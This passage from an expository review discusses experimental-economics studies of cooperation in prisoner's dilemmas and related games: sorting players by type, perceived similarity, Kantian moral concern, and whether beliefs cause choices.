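Each figure comes from only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. Still, Junikka and colleagues had expected the announcement to encourage the top group and discourage the bottom one, and they point to two earlier experiments in which information about group members also made no difference. One explanation they suggest is the false consensus effect, a tendency to think one's own behaviour is common. Subjects who already assumed their partners were like them would have learned nothing new from the announcement.

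Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, sorted people by a more direct measure of type and let them play repeatedly with the same partner. Their experiments had 1,074 participants in Cologne and Bonn. Mutual cooperation paid €15 each and mutual defection €10 each. When only one player defected, the defector got €25 and the cooperator got nothing. This is a donation game with b = 15 and c = 10, with €10 added to each payoff.

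Participants first said what they would do in a single game if their partner had already cooperated, and if their partner had already defected. Kölle and colleagues called those who would cooperate with a cooperator prosocial (44 per cent) and the rest selfish, then formed groups, usually of ten, that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed. Participants played 20 repeated games within their group, each with a new partner. After every round the game had a 60 per cent chance of continuing. Purely selfish players would need a chance of at least 67 per cent to sustain cooperation in this game by threatening to defect later.

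| Experiment | All-prosocial groups | All-selfish groups |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew the composition of their group | 72% | 18% |
| Participants did not know | 68% | 22% |
| Participants knew, and games continued with 80 per cent probability | 85% | 40% |

In the first round of each repeated game, mixed groups, in which about half the members were prosocial, had an average cooperation rate of 35 per cent, while the two kinds of segregated group together averaged 45 per cent. Cooperation in mixed groups started at an intermediate level but fell over time to about the level of the selfish groups. Segregation therefore preserved cooperation that prosocial people gave up when they had to play with selfish ones.

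This effect comes mainly from grouping people of the same type together. Participants learned how the groups worked only after making the choices that determined their type, so they couldn't cooperate to get into a better group. Incentives also mattered, since cooperation in selfish groups more than doubled when games were likely to last longer.

The announcement itself made little difference, which agrees with Junikka and colleagues' result. But the percentages cover 20 repeated games, so participants who had not heard the announcement could learn from experience what their group was like.

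### Making partners seem similar

In all these experiments the researchers controlled whom people met. Fischer instead varied how similar people thought their partner was. According to his theory of perceived similarity, people cooperate when they think the chance that both will make the same choice exceeds a threshold calculated from the payoffs. In 2009 he reported an experiment with 215 undergraduates, who played prisoner's dilemmas with two different thresholds after he had led them to see their partner as more or less similar to themselves. They cooperated at these rates:

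| Similarity threshold | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

Fischer manipulated similarity, so the difference cannot have arisen because people who had decided to cooperate then judged their partner to be similar. High similarity raised cooperation by 26 percentage points at the lower threshold and by 9 at the higher one. Another manipulation had a larger effect at the higher threshold, raising cooperation from 40 to 70 per cent there and from 67 to 80 per cent at the lower one.

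Both patterns are consistent with the theory, because the size of the effect depends on how many people the manipulation moves across the threshold. A manipulation that raised everyone's estimate from 0.65 to 0.75, for example, would change nobody's choice at either threshold in the 2009 experiment. To test the theory more strictly, researchers would need to know people's estimates as well as their choices.

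*The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a thesis from the University of Delaware, deals with one rival explanation, which is that similar people simply look more trustworthy. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* used 125 photographs of faces, which some participants rated for trustworthiness and others for similarity to themselves. A new group then said how likely they would be to cooperate with the person pictured in each of 54 trials. They were more willing to cooperate with people who looked similar, even after controlling for trustworthiness, and in games with lower thresholds. But the thesis found no sign that the effect of similarity depended on the threshold, as Fischer's theory predicts. (Participants rated their willingness to cooperate, which may differ from what they would do in an actual game.)

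In 2023 Fischer and a colleague studied similarity that arises naturally when two strangers meet. They seated 504 students side by side in pairs in a laboratory. The students guessed whether each of 12 sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's hits and misses or from coin tosses. They kept their first six answers hidden and showed their partner the last six. They then went to separate cubicles and played a single game for money. After choosing, but before learning the result, they rated how closely their partner's thinking resembled their own.

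Each pair played one of eight games: two prisoner's dilemmas, three games of chicken (which has the same structure as the snowdrift game), and three versions of the battle of the sexes in which the two ways of failing to coordinate paid different amounts.

| Game | Cooperation at thresholds of about 0.35, 0.61 and 0.83 | Partner rated less similar | Partner rated more similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | –, 73.6%, 43.5% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
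| Chicken | 95.2%, 62.7%, 54.7% | 51.1% | 77.5% |
| Battle of the sexes | 80.0%, 47.4%, 41.9% | 44.8% | 62.0% |

(A prisoner's dilemma can't have a threshold below 0.5.)

Both predictions held in all three games, but many other theories also predict more cooperation at lower thresholds. In both prisoner's dilemmas the highest payoff was 20 and the lowest was 1. Thresholds of 0.61 and 0.83 therefore mean that mutual cooperation gave each player about 12 points more than mutual defection in one game and about 4 more in the other. Altruists, magical thinkers and people who like to return a favour would all have had more reason to cooperate in the game with the lower threshold.

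The similarity ratings would be better evidence for the theory if people had given them before choosing. Someone who had just cooperated might have rated the partner as similar because it was comforting to think that the partner had cooperated too. People did give higher ratings when more of the visible answers had matched (a correlation of 0.37), so the ratings weren't entirely invented afterwards. A stronger test would be whether the number of matching answers, which was settled before anyone chose, predicted cooperation by itself.

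Even if perceived similarity causes cooperation, it may do so only because people are kinder to those who resemble them. *Similarity predicts cross-national social preferences* treats similarity as a cue for how much people care about members of other nations, and mentions the idea that similarity signals kinship. The test described earlier, in which the partner receives a payoff but makes no choice, could settle whether kindness explains the cooperation, since similarity should then matter only if it works through kindness.

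### Measuring Kantian concern

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tried to separate concern for others from the *homo moralis* motive, which is to ask what would happen if the other person did the same. The "lemon" in the title is a product sold with a hidden defect. In each of 20 decisions, a person could leave both payoffs as they were or gain points while a passive partner lost a larger or smaller amount. In one decision, the person started with 250 points and the partner with 240, and the person could change these to 300 and 100.

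The 453 participants in Toulouse saw such decisions in one of two forms. In the "veil of ignorance" form, they were told that they had an equal chance of being the active or the passive person, and said what they would do if they were active. In the other form, they were told that they were active. The roles were random in both forms, so only the description differed.

The description should not matter to someone who only dislikes being further ahead of the partner. If the gain is G and the partner's loss is L, such a person takes the gain when

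G > β(G + L),

where β measures the dislike of being ahead. Someone with a degree of morality κ who has the role reversal in mind also considers how much they would lose as the passive person if the other did the same. They take the gain only when

G − κL > β(G + L).

People who switch from the selfish to the unselfish option when the description mentions the chance of being passive therefore reveal a positive κ.

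When the same people chose both with and without the veil of ignorance, the veil lowered the share of selfish choices by about 15 percentage points in a neutral description and by 19 when the experimenters described the choice as selling a defective good. These participants always faced the veil second, so the order may have affected the results. Comparisons between different people, which avoid this problem, showed a similar drop of 18 points for the defective good but only about 7 points for the neutral description, and this smaller drop was only weakly significant.

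Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate κ at 0.26 in the neutral description and 0.23 in the market one, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimates for β are 0.19 and 0.10, so describing the choice as a sale seems to have made people care less about being ahead while hardly changing their Kantian concern. With the neutral estimates, the average person would take the 50 points in the example when told that they were active, because 50 exceeds 0.19 × 190, or about 36. Under the veil of ignorance, they would also subtract 0.26 × 140, or about 36, from the gain, and so would refuse.

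In a two-type model, about 55 per cent of people in the neutral condition are mainly averse to being ahead (β = 0.33, κ = 0.12). The others have no clear aversion to being ahead but a stronger Kantian concern (κ = 0.34). These estimates exclude people who never changed a choice between the two forms, though the average estimates for the full sample are similar.

The method assumes that role uncertainty activates Kantian concern and leaves β unchanged. But imagining oneself as the passive person might also increase sympathy for that person, and the estimate of κ would then include this extra sympathy.

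A false belief could also produce the same choices. Someone who thinks there is a probability κ that the other person will make the same choice as them subtracts κL from the gain under the veil of ignorance. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge this similarity to magical thinking and prefer the moral interpretation partly because it doesn't require people to hold false beliefs. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but the choices fit either interpretation.

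### Whether belief causes choice

An experimenter could ask people what they expect their partner to do, but the answers would be hard to interpret. People who cooperate tend to expect cooperation from others. The expectation may lead them to cooperate, but they might also use their own choice to predict other people's, or look for a belief that justifies what they have already done. Upbringing or experience could also make people both cooperative and trusting.

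The best evidence that expectations affect choices comes from the single game that Kölle and colleagues used to sort people into types. Participants said how they would respond to each possible choice by their partner. Of these participants, 44 per cent would cooperate if their partner had cooperated, and 7 per cent would if their partner had defected. Differences in personality can't explain the gap, because the same people answered both questions. The experimenters also specified the partner's choice, so participants couldn't adjust their belief about it to suit their own choice.

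The partner's choice matters here, and it corresponds to the believed share m in the earlier models. The believed index ω plays no part, because magical thinkers have no reason to cooperate once they know what their partner has done. The 44 per cent who cooperated with a cooperator must have had another motive, such as concern for their partner or a wish to return a favour. People with such a motive cooperate more when they expect cooperation, so they can produce the usual link between belief and choice without believing in assortment.

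This could also explain Fischer's results. If similarity makes people expect cooperation, those who like to return it will cooperate more, even if they see no connection between their own choice and their partner's. His manipulation shows that perceived similarity can cause cooperation, but not whether it does so through ω, m or kindness.

Kölle and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if they moved first, and 37 per cent chose to cooperate. A first mover can influence their partner, since cooperating raises the chance of a cooperative reply from 7 to 44 per cent. That increase of 37 percentage points is well below the threshold c/b, which is 67 per cent in this game, so a first mover would earn less on average by cooperating (€6.60) than by defecting (€11.05). Those who cooperated may have overestimated their influence, or they may have been willing to give up about €4.45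 to do what they thought was right.
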